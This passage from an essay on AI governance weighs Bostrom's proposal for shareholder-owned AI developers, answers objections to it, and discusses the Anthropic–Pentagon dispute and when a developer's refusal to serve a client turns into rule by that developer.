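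| Intelsat | Member states, by investment and use | Business incentives, official legitimacy and better tax terms for foreign members | Needs a treaty and state money, and shuts out private investors whose interests might protect it |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, under a host government's rules | Quick to adopt, privately funded and close to what exists | Relies on the host government to restrain itself |

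None of the four would by itself stop other countries from building their own systems. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with a rival network, Intersputnik. Bostrom allows that China might close its own projects for a jointly run body even if it wouldn't for an American company, which would be a strong argument for the international models. But he thinks the chance of all the major powers agreeing to this is remote at present. His preference for companies therefore depends more on what is achievable soon than on what would be best.

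### Objections and replies

Some readers object that the model would give enormous wealth and influence to founders and early investors whom they blame for making human extinction more likely. Bostrom replies that these people invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax them more heavily, perhaps with an extra 10 per cent on personal incomes above a trillion dollars, but a rate close to 100 per cent would amount to confiscation and be incompatible with the model.

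Others worry that company leaders would use the system for their own ends. Bostrom answers that officials, university heads and charity executives also abuse their positions, so this counts against companies only if their leaders are worse. They may well be worse where a founder permanently controls a majority of the votes. But a secret government project could be just as hard to check, and it would have military backing.

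Critics also asked whether governments should let AI companies profit from activities that endanger everyone else. Bostrom says governments could ban such activities under his model. The critics can fairly reply that he recommends the model partly because it would suit the companies' present leaders and investors, and that strict enough rules would not. Those who think nobody should build superintelligence have a more basic complaint, that the model may make it easier to build.

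Share ownership could also weaken the dual veto. Bostrom wants politicians and other powerful people to own shares so that they will defend the company's independence, but this would also give them a reason to approve whatever raises the shares' value. If the government approved every harmful project that the company approved, its veto would be worthless, and half of all harmful projects would go ahead instead of a quarter.

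Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests how much Washington would have to give up. Bostrom had warned that AI companies might be easier targets for seizure than ordinary defence contractors, because they create fewer jobs and could make extraordinary profits. The US government threatened to take Claude on its own terms over two contract clauses, so it seems unlikely to promise never to take anything more valuable.

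Bostrom concedes that regulation won't keep pace with very fast progress. In that case, he writes, the outcome will depend more on "the values and competence of the specific individuals who occupy key positions". Spreading the shares more widely would do little to reduce that dependence.

### When refusal becomes rule

If no client is safe to obey completely, developers who sometimes refuse may protect everyone else. Suppose that 80 of a client's next 100 orders would help humanity and 20 would harm it. An obedient developer carries out all of them. Another developer refuses half of the harmful orders and, by mistake, a tenth of the good ones, so it carries out 72 good orders and 10 harmful ones. If a harmful order does as much harm as a good one does good, their net scores are 60 and 62, and the choice of developer hardly matters. If a harmful order does ten times as much harm, the scores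 are −120 and −28.

The benefit of a developer's refusals depends on its judgement. If it refused good and harmful orders equally often, its choices would be no better than chance, although even random refusals would help if harmful orders did enough damage. The benefit also depends on whether the client can use another developer. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic's broke down. If four companies could do the work and each independently refused a harmful order half the time, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen. The bomb scientists who signed Szilard's petition had even less effect, because the Army already had the bomb.

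A refusal therefore has the most effect when nobody can replace the developer, which is also when refusing comes closest to governing. A small supplier that refuses on moral grounds can't reasonably be accused of seizing power, but the only company with a working superintelligence could decide a country's defence policy by declining to help with parts of it.

Whether this becomes rule by developers depends partly on how they refuse. A client can plan around limits published in advance or look for another supplier, but a company that reserves the right to approve each operation shares command of it. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders asked for something like this when they said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to the limits. Lin found no evidence in the record that the company had sought any control over operations beyond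 its usage policy, and Amodei said it had never tried to limit the military's use of Claude "in an ad hoc manner".

A developer who declines to help is also doing something very different from one who secretly trains a system to disobey, or uses it to impose their own plans. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd without taking over the government, but turning his gun on the ministers would be a takeover, however good his reasons.

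The last condition is that somebody can overrule or replace the developers if their judgement is bad. A legislature can do this by passing a law, if the developers would still have to obey it. Inside Anthropic, the trust has some of this power because it can choose directors, but the founders control just over half of the votes on most other matters. The founders' independence from the Pentagon may protect the public from a dangerous client. But if their company got far enough ahead of its rivals, the public would need protection from the founders as well, and the government they had refused might be best placed to provide it.
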